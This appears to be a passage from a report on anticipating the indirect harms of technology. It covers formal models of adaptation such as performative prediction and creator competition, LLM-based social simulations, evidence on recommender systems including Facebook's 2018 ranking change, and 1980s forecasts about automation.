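A red-team exercise can show that employers might buy screening software, but not how many would buy it or how much applicants would change their letters in response. Formal models of adaptation try to calculate these responses. The modeller lists the actors, their options and their goals, then works out what happens when they all choose the options that suit them best.

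### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

In the early 1970s many central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. Each country chose the measure of money that had tracked total incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these links between money and incomes had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for whichever measure a country had made its target. He told a conference in Sydney that any pattern found in past figures "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted account of the episode, he calls this a throwaway line based on limited observation. Most people now quote Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

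A measure can also fail without anyone adapting to it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this happens. For example, if a firm hires the applicant with the highest test score, that person will usually perform slightly worse than the score suggested, because part of a top score is luck. Only failures in which people change their behaviour can produce indirect harm.

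In the 1970s, governments used large statistical models of the economy to compare policies, partly because the models forecast the near future well. The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that accurate forecasts were no evidence that the models could predict the effects of a new policy. The equations summarised how people made decisions under existing policies, and people decide differently when policy changes.

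One of his examples is consumer spending. Suppose people spend 90% of any extra income they expect to last and save any windfall. If half of the past variation in incomes was temporary, people will have spent, on average, about 45p of each extra pound. That figure will give good forecasts as long as incomes vary as they did before. But if the government announces a permanent tax cut and people believe it, they will spend 90p of each extra pound, twice the earlier figure.

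### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put this idea into the mathematics of machine learning. Developers usually assume that their data come from a fixed distribution, and they choose the model settings, written θ, that give the smallest average error on it. If people respond to the predictions, the distribution depends on the model in use, so it becomes D(θ). The error that matters is then the performative risk:

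PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Z is a case (such as a borrower and whether they repaid), ℓ is the error on that case, and E means the average. The settings θ affect both the predictions and the cases.

Developers often deal with changing data by retraining, which means fitting a new model to the data that people produced under the old one. In symbols, θₜ₊₁ is the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] when Z comes from D(θₜ). A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged.

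Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4% of a group would default if the bank predicted no risk, and that each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point of defaults. If the bank predicts 4%, then 6% default. It retrains and predicts 6%, and 7% default. The predictions approach 8%, which is stable because 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 8. Someone who audited the model only for accuracy would then find nothing wrong, because the prediction is exactly right, even though it causes half of the defaults.

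Retraining converges to a single stable point if people respond weakly enough. The condition that Perdomo and colleagues prove is

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most the data distribution can shift per unit change in θ. γ is a minimum for how sharply the error function curves, and β is a maximum for how fast its slope changes as the model or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the bank example, with squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is 0.5, so the gap to 8% halves with each retraining. If each predicted point added 1.2 points of defaults, the predictions would keep climbing.

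Retraining can also fail to converge. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. A high prediction therefore leads to a low outcome, much as with the Covid-19 forecast that made officials impose distancing, and the retrained predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

The theory assumes that a model produces the same distribution whenever someone deploys it. That is reasonable for borrowers who can return to their earlier behaviour, but many chains of adaptation have lasting effects. If an American city had closed its new highway after twenty years, the shops that had moved to the suburbs would not have returned straight away.

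### A ranking that rewards provocation

A simple example shows why a company can test a change carefully and still miss its main effect. Suppose a platform ranks posts partly by how provocative they are, because provocative posts get more replies. A creator chooses a level of provocation x. The reward in extra views is wx, where w is the weight that the ranking gives to provocation. The cost is x²/2, since a mildly provocative phrase costs little but going much further loses friends and sponsors. The creator therefore maximises

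wx − x²/2.

At provocation level x, a small increase adds w per unit to the creator's net reward and subtracts x per unit, so the creator stops at x = w. If the platform raises w from 0.2 to 0.6, the creator raises provocation from 0.2 to 0.6. With w at 0.6, staying at 0.2 would give a net reward of 0.10, while moving to 0.6 gives 0.18.

Before launch, the platform tests the new ranking for a week on existing posts. Creators wrote those posts under the old weight, so their average provocation is still 0.2. The test can show whether viewers reply more when provocative posts are at the top, but not that creators will write more of them.

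A longer trial may not help either. If only 1% of viewers see the new ranking, the average weight a creator faces is 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.204, so even a creator who adapts perfectly will raise provocation by only 2%. To see the full response, the platform would have to use the new weight for a fairly self-contained group of creators and viewers, such as a whole country, and wait for the creators to learn.

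How much provocation rises depends on assumptions that the platform could check.

| Assumption | Average provocation, before and after | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.2 to 0.6 | 200% |
| The cost is x³/3, so x = √w | 0.45 to 0.77 | 73% |
| Creators enjoy provocation and would choose 0.4 with no reward, so x = 0.4 + w | 0.6 to 1.0 | 67% |
| Only a quarter of creators respond | 0.2 to 0.3 | 50% |
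| Creators cannot tell what the ranking rewards | 0.2 to 0.2 | None |

Provocation rises in every row where creators notice the change, so warning of a rise requires few assumptions. Estimating its size requires data on creators' costs and habits. A company planning a change like Facebook's in 2018 could interview creators or look at how they responded to earlier changes.

### Creators who compete

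The creator in this example has no rivals, but real creators compete for a limited number of recommendations. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024), a review of such models, explains that researchers usually treat the competition as a game and look for its equilibria. In an equilibrium, no creator can do better by changing their own content while the others keep theirs.

In *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024), creators each choose an amount of quality and an amount of "gaming", such as clickbait or outrage. Both increase engagement (clicks, replies or viewing time), but gaming does so at a lower production cost and makes the content worse for viewers. The platform recommends the most engaging item that the viewer would accept. Creators earn 1 if the platform recommends their content, and they pay to produce it either way.

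Suppose a plain post is worth 1 to a viewer, each unit of quality adds 1, and each unit of clickbait subtracts 1. A creator can then use one unit of clickbait without losing the viewer, but must add one unit of quality to use two. Higher quality therefore lets creators use more clickbait, and the best-made content also has the most clickbait.

A platform that makes clickbait harder to produce can therefore reduce quality too, because creators add quality only to support the clickbait. No creator will spend more than 1, the value of being chosen. If quality costs 1 per unit and clickbait is free, the most a creator will produce is one unit of quality with two of clickbait. If clickbait instead costs 0.5 per unit, the most is about 0.33 units of quality with 1.33 of clickbait.

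The same competition can leave viewers worse off than random recommendations would. If the platform picks at random among acceptable posts, creators gain nothing from extra effort, so they publish plain posts worth 1 to the viewer. Under engagement ranking, the biggest spender's post is worth 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Immorlica and colleagues also prove that ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality, even though it gets the most engagement possible from any fixed set of posts. A trial on existing posts would therefore favour engagement ranking even where quality ranking would produce more engagement once creators adapted.

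The evidence for the model is thin. The researchers used a survey in which 1,730 people rated tweets from their own feeds, with anger as the measure of gaming and likes as the measure of quality. Angrier tweets tended to have more likes, but the correlation was weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and close to zero for non-political tweets in the chronological feed. Likes are also a doubtful measure of quality, since people may like an angry tweet because it is angry.

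Models of competition can also predict that creators will make similar content. Suppose 70 viewers want football and 30 want gardening, and creators on the same topic share its viewers equally. With two creators, both choose football and get 35 viewers each, because switching to gardening would bring only 30, so the viewers who want gardening get nothing. With three creators, one chooses gardening, because a third of the football audience is only about 23. Whether a recommender leads to sameness can therefore depend on the number of creators and how viewers' tastes are divided, so these models don't support a general warning that "algorithms make everything alike".

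*PPA-Game* (2024), which studies a more general version of this game, notes that much of the earlier work examines equilibria and largely overlooks how creators reach them. This matters for foresight because an equilibrium alone doesn't show how long creators will take to reach it. They might take a month or ten years, or the platform might change its ranking again before they get there.

### Simulated people

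Agent-based simulation can show how a system changes over time as well as where it ends up. A computer gives each simulated person, or agent, a rule for acting, lets the agents act in turn and updates everyone's situation. In a 1971 model, Thomas Schelling showed that people who would be content in a mixed neighbourhood can still produce segregated ones, because each move changes the neighbourhood for those who remain.

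Researchers used to write every rule for simulated people's behavior by hand, but they can now give a language model a biography and ask it what that person would do. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) used this method to build a small social network with 500 users based on respondents to an American election survey. At each step, a user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. Half of each user's feed came from accounts they followed and half from popular posts by strangers. The researchers ran the simulation five times, for 10,000 steps each.

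The users sorted themselves by party, with about 92% of links staying within a party. A tenth of the users had 75 to 80% of the followers. More partisan users also had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11). The researchers then tested six proposed remedies, in more extreme versions than a real platform would probably adopt.

Showing strangers' posts in time order, regardless of popularity, spread attention much more evenly. The most popular user's follower count fell from about 203 to 56, but partisanship and influence became more closely linked. Favouring posts that showed empathy and reasoning weakened that link and cut the within-party share to about 87%, but concentrated attention on fewer posts. Showing people more posts from the other party, hiding biographies and hiding follower counts all changed little.

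Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. Their results support this for party sorting, which persisted in the time-ordered feed. The evidence is weaker for unequal attention, because the original feed already promoted popular posts and inequality fell sharply when they removed that feature. The simulated users also gained nothing from attention and could not leave, so the experiment omits the response behind the ranking example.

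### Do simulated people behave like real ones?

Some evidence on using language models to simulate people is encouraging. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) cites a project in which language models reproduced about 75% of 156 psychology and management experiments. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) compared 13,835 simulated users with people in an earlier YouTube experiment. In the YouTube experiment, each extra percentage point of news in the recommendations raised news's share of viewing by 1.36 points. In the simulation, each extra point of news in the feed raised news's share of likes, comments, reposts and follows by 1.33 points when a smaller amount of news was added and 1.11 points when a larger amount was added.

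The match is impressive, although liking a post differs from watching a video. But it covers only people's immediate response to a changed feed. The simulation had no personalised feeds or feedback loops, so it could not show how creators would react. Moving news to the top of the feed had by far the largest effect in the simulation, but Li and colleagues advise treating this result with caution. People scroll down a feed, while a language model receives it all as one long text and may give more weight to the beginning for different reasons.

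Chains of adaptation depend on what people do after several rounds, and simulated people seem to be less realistic by then. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) ran twelve models through well-known experiments. In one, players repeatedly decide how much money to put into a shared pot. People typically start by giving about half of their money and give less as the rounds go on. Eight of the eleven models with usable results gave about as much as people do in the first round, but none did by the end.

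Bin Tareaf also tested whether the models were responding to incentives or reproducing results from experiments in their training data. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and if the other refuses, both normally get nothing. He changed the rules so that the second player got 40 points for refusing, so it made sense to refuse any offer below 40. Of the twelve models, only the one trained to reason set its minimum acceptable offer correctly.

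The Lucas critique applies here too. A simulation can reproduce past behaviour well and still fail when a new rule changes incentives, which is the situation forecasters need it for. All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the best models of late 2026 may do better.

Results can also depend on details that should not matter. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play a game in which each could cooperate or betray the other. Reformatting a player's character description from a paragraph to bullet points, with the same content, cut cooperation by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2 but changed it by about one point with DeepSeek-V3.2. Larooij and Törnberg repeated their basic simulation with two other models and found the same broad patterns, so their results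 are less likely to be an accident of one model.

A simulation can mislead even when its totals are correct. According to *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), simulated groups can match human groups overall while the individuals in them behave differently. For example, half of real creators might respond strongly to a ranking change and half ignore it, while every simulated creator responds moderately. The averages would match, but a rule aimed at the most responsive creators would work in reality and appear useless in the simulation.

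For now, these simulations are better for finding possible responses than for estimating their size. Bin Tareaf similarly concludes that they support only exploratory claims.

### What the modeller has to know already

All these models depend on the modeller choosing the right actors, options and payoffs in advance. The creators in *Clickbait vs. Quality* can choose their levels of quality and gaming, but they cannot buy fake followers or move to another platform. The game also has no advertisers or political parties, so it cannot show a party changing its policies to suit the ranking. Role-play by people can help because a player may do something the modeller had not thought of.

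Once somebody has supplied the list, even a crude model can help identify which fact to measure. In the application-writing example, a recruiter spends six minutes on each application and each vacancy attracts 100. Suppose screening software costs as much per vacancy as five hours of the recruiter's time, and employers buy it when reading the applications beyond those 100 would cost more than that. They will then buy it when applications pass 150 per vacancy. A labour ministry that knew this would watch for that number, or a lower one if the software's price fell.

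### Did the models come before the harm?

Modellers may choose their assumptions after seeing the outcome, in which case their models only explain what everyone already knows. Checking whether a model was published before the outcome is a partial test of this.

The best case for these models comes from economics. In the 1960s, records showed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and the main statistical models implied that governments could keep unemployment down by accepting more inflation. Edmund Phelps in 1967 and Milton Friedman in 1968 argued that this would not last. Workers would come to expect the inflation and ask for higher wages, and unemployment would return to its old level while inflation stayed high. In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment were both high. Oil prices had also jumped, and some economists who looked for changes in people's behaviour thought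 the rise had other main causes. Still, Phelps and Friedman had predicted the effect and proposed a mechanism years in advance, contradicting the leading models.

Models of recommender systems have a much weaker record of anticipating harms. The earliest creator-competition model cited in *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (2023) is from 2017, although a 2011 paper had already modelled how people who want attention choose the quality of what they post online. But Facebook announced measures against clickbait in 2014, ten years before Immorlica and colleagues published a model of it, and the reports of divisive and addictive content that they cite are from 2020 to 2022. Larooij and Törnberg likewise set out to reproduce problems that other researchers had already described.

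Modelling might have given a warning in the ranking example. The model needs only Goodhart's remark from 1975 and some school calculus, so a platform's own analysts could have written it down before launching any engagement ranking. But they would have had to think of creators as people who respond to the ranking, which is easier in hindsight.

Some of the newer models make predictions that nobody has yet checked. Li and colleagues predict that people will engage somewhat more with news posts that appear to come from celebrities, and they know of no comparable experiment with people. *Clickbait vs. Quality* predicts that making clickbait more costly can lower quality, which is a harder test of its model because most people would expect the opposite. A platform could check this prediction the next time it penalises misleading headlines.

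## What was foreseen about recommender systems

A recommender system is software that chooses and ranks what each user sees, usually by predicting how that user will respond. Writers began worrying about the social effects of these systems before they were available to the public. Researchers have since run large experiments on them, so the early warnings can be compared with later measurements.

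### Warnings from 1990 to 2011

In 1990, before the web was public, about two-thirds of American adults got their news from television. That year, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Critical Connections* examined how cable channels, electronic bulletin boards and computerised campaigns might affect politics and culture. Cable companies had started selling politicians access to particular kinds of household. The report described a fear that this targeting would fragment the body politic, because a candidate could tell each audience what it wanted to hear and voters would learn less about other points of view.

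OTA also expected new gatekeepers to decide which messages reach the public. Parties, newspapers and government agencies were losing that role to political consultants, media consultants and private vendors, who paid more attention to the market and less to political norms. OTA doubted that more channels would bring more variety. By 1969 the national networks supplied 82% of their affiliates' prime-time programmes, although regulators had hoped for local television. Much of what cable added was Hollywood films and old network series.

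OTA thought people would need "navigational tools" to find anything among so many channels, just as they needed television guides and telephone books. One option it gave Congress was to make the most important tools common carriers, which must serve everyone on equal terms. Search engines and feeds now do this job, but Congress has never made them common carriers.

These warnings meet several parts of the standard. OTA named effects and mechanisms, and reported them to the House committee that had asked for the study. But it didn't estimate how large the effects would be or when they would occur. It also reported some people's fear that targeting might divide the public alongside others' hope that it might help citizens find allies and organise. Listing both outcomes made the forecast hard to get wrong, but gave legislators little reason to act.

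Forecasters in the 1990s came closer to describing recommender systems. In a 1992 paper listed in Elon University's database of early internet predictions, Starr Roxanne Hiltz and Murray Turoff expected readers to submit a profile of their interests and receive a newspaper tailored to it. They expected individuals and small organisations to do the selecting. They correctly predicted tailored news and the decline of newspapers, but a few very large companies came to do most of the selecting, and these companies usually inferred readers' interests from their clicks instead of asking for a profile.

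In 1996 Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson built a mathematical model of how better search could divide people. People have time for only so many contacts, and better search lets them choose those contacts by interest instead of location. In the model, the population splits into separate groups if people mostly want contacts like themselves, but mixes more than before if they want variety. A year later, in an article that popularised the term "recommender systems", Paul Resnick and Hal Varian pointed out that content owners might flood such a system with praise for their own material. They were describing producers who adapt to the system by faking ratings, not by changing the content.

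The best-known warnings came later. In *Republic.com* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people who could filter their news would mostly read what they already agreed with. Because like-minded people tend to move towards more extreme views when they talk to one another, he argued, citizens' views would grow further apart. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the activist Eli Pariser attributed more of the problem to software. He had noticed that posts by conservative friends were disappearing from his Facebook feed because he clicked on them less often than on posts by liberal friends. Pariser also foresaw part of how measuring clicks would affect publishers, describing a Chilean newspaper that followed up stories with many clicks and dropped those with few.

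One of the most accurate warnings was *EPIC 2014*, a short film released in 2004 by two journalists, Robin Sloan and Matt Thompson. It presents an imaginary history of the news business, told from the year 2014. In it, a merged Google and Amazon assembles a different news package for each person, based on their habits and social network, and pays contributors according to how popular their work is. For too many people, the result is "narrow, shallow, and sensational". The film describes an effect and its mechanism and gives a date, but it tells a single story rather than offering a set of scenarios, and its makers did not address it to anyone in particular who could act.

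### What ranking puts in the feed

Sunstein and Pariser both expected one-sided feeds, and many feeds are one-sided. Academics working with Meta, Facebook's owner, reported in 2023 that the median American Facebook user got about half of what they saw in 2020 from politically like-minded sources and 15% from sources on the other side. In data on 208 million American users, they also found a large set of news sources with an almost entirely conservative audience.

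Ranking seems to explain only a little of this. Facebook's own researchers estimated in 2015 that ranking reduced the opposing news people saw by about 5% for conservatives and 8% for liberals. On X, formerly Twitter, ranking showed Democrats more opposing posts. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 100 posts that hundreds of users would have seen in a ranked feed and in a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows. Conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political posts in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3% in their ranked ones, so Democrats had done most of the narrowing themselves by choosing whom to follow.

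An earlier Twitter study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), points in the same direction. In February 2023, the researchers asked 806 users about the first ten tweets in their ranked feeds and the ten newest from accounts they followed. They then built a third feed for each user from the tweets that user said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. On this evidence, Sunstein, who stressed readers' choices, was closer to the truth than Pariser.

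Defenders of the filter-bubble idea can reply that ranking also influences whom people follow, so a comparison with a chronological feed understates its effect. Some of the best-known studies were also done after the platforms had changed. Researchers found that people often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions or links from other sites rather than YouTube's recommendations. But YouTube had begun recommending fewer "borderline" videos in 2019, after heavy criticism, and outsiders cannot test the earlier recommender. If the critics prompted that change, their warning may look false partly because the change reduced the harm they described.

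In the study by Milli and colleagues, the clearest effect of ranking was that users saw more posts attacking the other political side. The filter-bubble warnings did not stress this effect; they predicted that people would seldom hear from the other side. Ranked tweets were more hostile to the user's political opponents than chronological ones by 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary). They were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they valued the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, so they were responding to political posts they would not have chosen.

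### What readers feel

People in the Twitter study felt 0.27 standard deviations angrier after reading ranked tweets and thought 0.17 standard deviations worse of their opponents. But the researchers asked about these feelings right after each tweet, so they might have passed within minutes.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues looked for longer-lasting effects in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an experiment that *Science* published in 2025. During the American presidential campaign in the summer of 2024, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post that expressed at least four. These posts made up about a tenth of an ordinary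 feed. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts far down some users' feeds for a week and added more of them to others'.

At the end, participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those who had seen fewer flagged posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers compare these effects to roughly three years of change in American partisan hostility, which makes them sound larger than they are. The 95% confidence interval for the group that saw fewer flagged posts runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero.

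The extension also changed how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, by about four or five points out of 100, but a survey after the experiment found no significant difference in either emotion. Most participants had not noticed any effect on their feeds. The extension did not significantly change how long people spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts. A platform could perhaps demote such posts without losing much business, although a week is too short to be sure.

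### What readers believe

Academics and Meta staff together ran the largest experiments, on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 presidential election. In one, 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users got either the normal ranked feed or a chronological one for about three months. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, the share of uncivil posts they saw fell by almost half, but the share from untrustworthy sources rose by about two-thirds. Their political opinions and their dislike of the other party did not change detectably. In another experiment, with 23,377 Facebook users, cutting posts from like-minded sources by about a third had no measurable effect on attitudes either.

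These results eased many fears about ranking, but they come from an unusual period. Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the time of the election, so the ranked feed in the comparison probably showed less of it than usual. The experiments also took the ranked feed away from people who had already used it for years.

Gauthier and colleagues paid 4,965 American X users to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed. In that group, 25.2% of those who switched to the ranked feed came to regard the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who did not switch. Those who switched also gave more priority to issues that Republicans cared about and took a less favourable view of Ukraine's president. People who switched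 from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not change their opinions, even though that comparison involved three times as many users. Neither switch affected party loyalty or dislike of the other party.

The likely explanation is that ranking introduced people to conservative activists, and some people started following them. Anyone who then turned ranking off would still see the accounts they had followed. By the end of the experiment, people who had switched ranking on had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had not. Finding no effect from turning ranking off is therefore weak evidence that turning it on had no effect.

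People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. The direction of the effect probably depends on the platform and its owner, and most of the change in opinion was among Republicans and independents. A change of opinion isn't necessarily a harm, but the finding supports OTA's view that it would matter a great deal who the new gatekeepers were. On X, posts by news organisations made up 27% of the chronological feed but only 11% of the ranked one, while posts by political activists made up a larger share of the ranked feed.

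### The dispute over teenagers

Researchers disagree much more about whether social media harms teenagers' mental health. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge argue that it is a major cause of the rise in depression among teenagers, especially girls, since about 2012. The rise followed the spread of smartphones, and heavy users are more likely to be depressed. Critics such as the psychologist Candice Odgers reply that unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Haidt and Twenge object that such averages mix social media with television, and girls with boys.

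Facebook's gradual arrival at American colleges between 2004 and 2006 provides better evidence about causes. Economists who compared colleges that got Facebook earlier with those that got it later found that it worsened students' mental health. But Facebook introduced its news feed only in September 2006, so this is mostly evidence about social media rather than recommender systems.

If there is a harm, part of it may be indirect. When Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues questioned American college students in 2023, the average TikTok user wanted about $59 to leave the app by themselves for four weeks, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, including themselves, to leave. A student without TikTok loses more as other people adopt it, just as a household without a car loses more as other people buy cars. None of the warnings described above came close to describing this. OTA had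 said only that new technology might contribute to personal isolation.

### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", showing users more from friends and family and less from businesses and the media. He presented this as good for their well-being and expected them to spend less time on the site. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, staff also wanted to reverse a decline in comments and other activity. Most of the evidence about what happened next comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave to the *Journal*, which reported on them in September 2021.

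Facebook gave one point for a like, five for a reaction such as a heart or an angry face, and 30 for a substantial comment. A long quarrel could earn as many points as a friendly conversation.

Publishers noticed the effects within months. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, wrote to a senior Facebook official about an article listing things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying. It had attracted about 16,000 comments, many attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed had trouble finding readers for its pieces on animals and self-care. Peretti complained that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or fall behind.

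Political parties told Facebook much the same. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and attributed the shift to the new ranking. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. According to an internal report from 2019, parties in several European countries also felt that going negative online was leading them into more extreme policies. If so, the ranking indirectly affected even voters who had never used Facebook.

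Staff had some warning before the change and plenty soon after it.

| Date | What people inside Facebook knew or did |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Facebook started counting reactions as five likes. One employee warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague agreed that it was possible |
| 2018 | Peretti complained, and data scientists then wrote of "unhealthy side effects" on news and politics |
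| 2019 | Staff recorded what the European parties had told them |
| Spring 2020 | Facebook stopped rewarding posts on politics and health for being likely to spread through long chains of sharing. Staff proposed extending this to other subjects, but Zuckerberg did not want to if it significantly reduced interactions |
| September 2020 | Facebook stopped counting angry reactions at all |
| August 2021 | Facebook said it was testing less weight on likely comments and shares for political posts |

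The *Washington Post* reported the 2017 exchange and the change to angry reactions in October 2021, from the same collection of documents.

This evidence has weaknesses. Peretti's company depended on traffic from Facebook, and politicians have an obvious reason to blame an algorithm for their own nastiness. The Polish figure is a party's estimate, and nobody published a count of the posts. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing long before it existed. Still, parties in different countries admitted to similar, embarrassing conduct and gave the same explanation for it. This is a strong case of indirect harm, even if its size is unknown. The software worked as designed, and publishers and parties broke no rules by tailoring their posts to it.

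### Why the feed experiments miss this

Each experiment changed what a small number of readers saw, while publishers and parties kept writing for everyone else. The Facebook experiment included 23,391 people, about one in 9,000 American users, which was too few to give any campaign manager a reason to change a slogan.

In a hypothetical example, 20% of political posts are hostile before a platform starts ranking posts by comments. Parties adapt by posting more hostile content, and the share rises to 40%. Ranking also moves hostile posts up the page, so they make up half of what people see. A researcher then gives some users a chronological feed, in which 40% of posts are hostile, and concludes that ranking adds 10 percentage points. The full effect is 30 points, but the comparison misses the 20 points from the parties' adaptation, because both groups see those extra hostile posts.

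The error can even reverse the result. If the platform also hides the worst posts, so that the ranked feed is only 35% hostile, ranking will appear to reduce hostility by five points in the experiment, when hostility has actually risen by 15.

Milli and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own study and in the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds. They write that if users have learned to produce what the ranking rewards, the ranking's long-term effect may be larger than the one the study measured. They add that the changes they found in readers' feelings may not last.

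To measure how producers respond, as in the simple creator model, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole countries, then compare what parties there and elsewhere post over the following year. Facebook had already run a trial on this scale. In October 2017 it moved publishers' posts out of the main feed in six countries, including Slovakia and Sri Lanka, and it ended the test the following March. Slovak publishers complained within days that readers' responses had collapsed.

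### How each method did

Each method gets credit in the table only for work with a date on it, and "could have" marks what a competent team would probably have found.

| Effect | Technology assessment | Scenarios | Second-order red-teaming | Formal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided feeds | Foreseen by OTA in 1990, without size or date | Foreseen in *EPIC 2014* | No known exercise, but could have | Foreseen in 1996, if people prefer their own kind |
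| More hostile posts in the feed | Missed by OTA | Partly foreseen, as "sensational" news | No known exercise, but could have by 2017 | Could have, given data on what people comment on |
| Publishers and parties writing for the ranking | Foreseen only for television | Partly foreseen, as pay by popularity | No known exercise, but could have by 2017 | Could have given the direction, but not the size |
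| Opinions that shift and stay shifted | Missed by OTA | Missed | Might have found the role of following | Could have shown that it was possible |
| Harm to teenagers (disputed) | Isolation mentioned, but not teenagers | Missed | Might have found the pressure to join | Could have shown why nobody leaves alone |

None of the early warnings meets the whole standard. OTA came closest on one-sided feeds because it gave a mechanism and informed lawmakers, but it did not estimate how many people would be affected or when. *EPIC 2014* gives a better mechanism and a nearly correct date. The 1996 model is easier to check than either because it shows the conditions required for the harm to occur. The entries for red-teaming are the most speculative, since they credit the method with results that nobody obtained.

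OTA correctly predicted that targeting would become central to politics, that gatekeepers would follow the market, and that people would depend on tools for finding things. In its chapters on democracy and culture, it did not foresee software that ranks each person's news by measured response, or publishers and parties that adapt to the ranking.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had made most of the observations needed to predict that recommender systems would promote provocative content. It described how television networks, competing to be first, declared Ronald Reagan the winner in 1980 before the polls had closed on the west coast. It noted that members of Congress gave speeches to an empty chamber because the cameras were on. It also expected pay-per-view television to give producers more direct feedback from their audiences. But OTA did not consider what would happen if a navigational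 tool counted the audience's reactions and put the most provocative items at the top.

Role-play could have raised that question. OTA's advisory panel included the head of news at National Public Radio and a political scientist who studied the media. If OTA had asked them to play a news editor and a campaign consultant competing for the top place in such a guide, they would probably have looked for whatever got a reaction. In 1990 this would have been a warning about a product that might never exist, and Congress could reasonably have waited to act.

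Facebook had no such excuse in 2017. It had chosen the weights, it dealt with publishers and political parties every day, and one of its own employees had raised the risk of clickbait. A second-order red team of editors and campaign staff could have worked out in an afternoon how publishers and parties would respond, and the creator model would have confirmed the direction of that response. Estimating its size would have taken a trial in a few countries. Facebook could then have lowered the weights without waiting for a new law, as it did for angry reactions three years later. EU law now requires the largest platforms to assess such risks before they make a major change.

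## What was foreseen about automation

Warnings about automation are older than warnings about recommender systems, and economists have had longer to measure automation's effects. When a factory replaces a welder with a robot, the lost job is the most visible effect. Indirect harms come later, as rival factories lose orders, shops near the factory lose customers, and the remaining workers lose skills they no longer practise.

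### Factories and offices in the 1980s

In the early 1980s, American manufacturers were buying more and more robots, and two recessions had already put many factory workers out of a job. Members of Congress wanted to know how the machines would affect employment, so the Office of Technology Assessment produced *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984), which covers robots, computer-controlled machine tools and computer-aided design.

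OTA expected no massive national job loss in the rest of the 1980s because the machines were immature, few factories had them, and the labour force was growing more slowly. Firms also tended to automate in good years, when they could shrink by not replacing people who left. OTA expected the harm to fall mainly on the East North Central states, such as Michigan and Ohio, and the Middle Atlantic states, such as Pennsylvania, where metalworking employed many people. Towns that depended on one company or industry were most at risk.

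It also forecast that demand would fall for clerks, labourers and operatives (people who run or feed machines) and rise for engineers, technicians and mechanics. American manufacturers employed 8.8 million operatives in 1980 but only 580,000 engineers, which meant that few people who lost jobs in the shrinking occupations could expect to find work in the growing ones. Few would find work making robots either, since about two-thirds of the jobs at robot manufacturers were white-collar.

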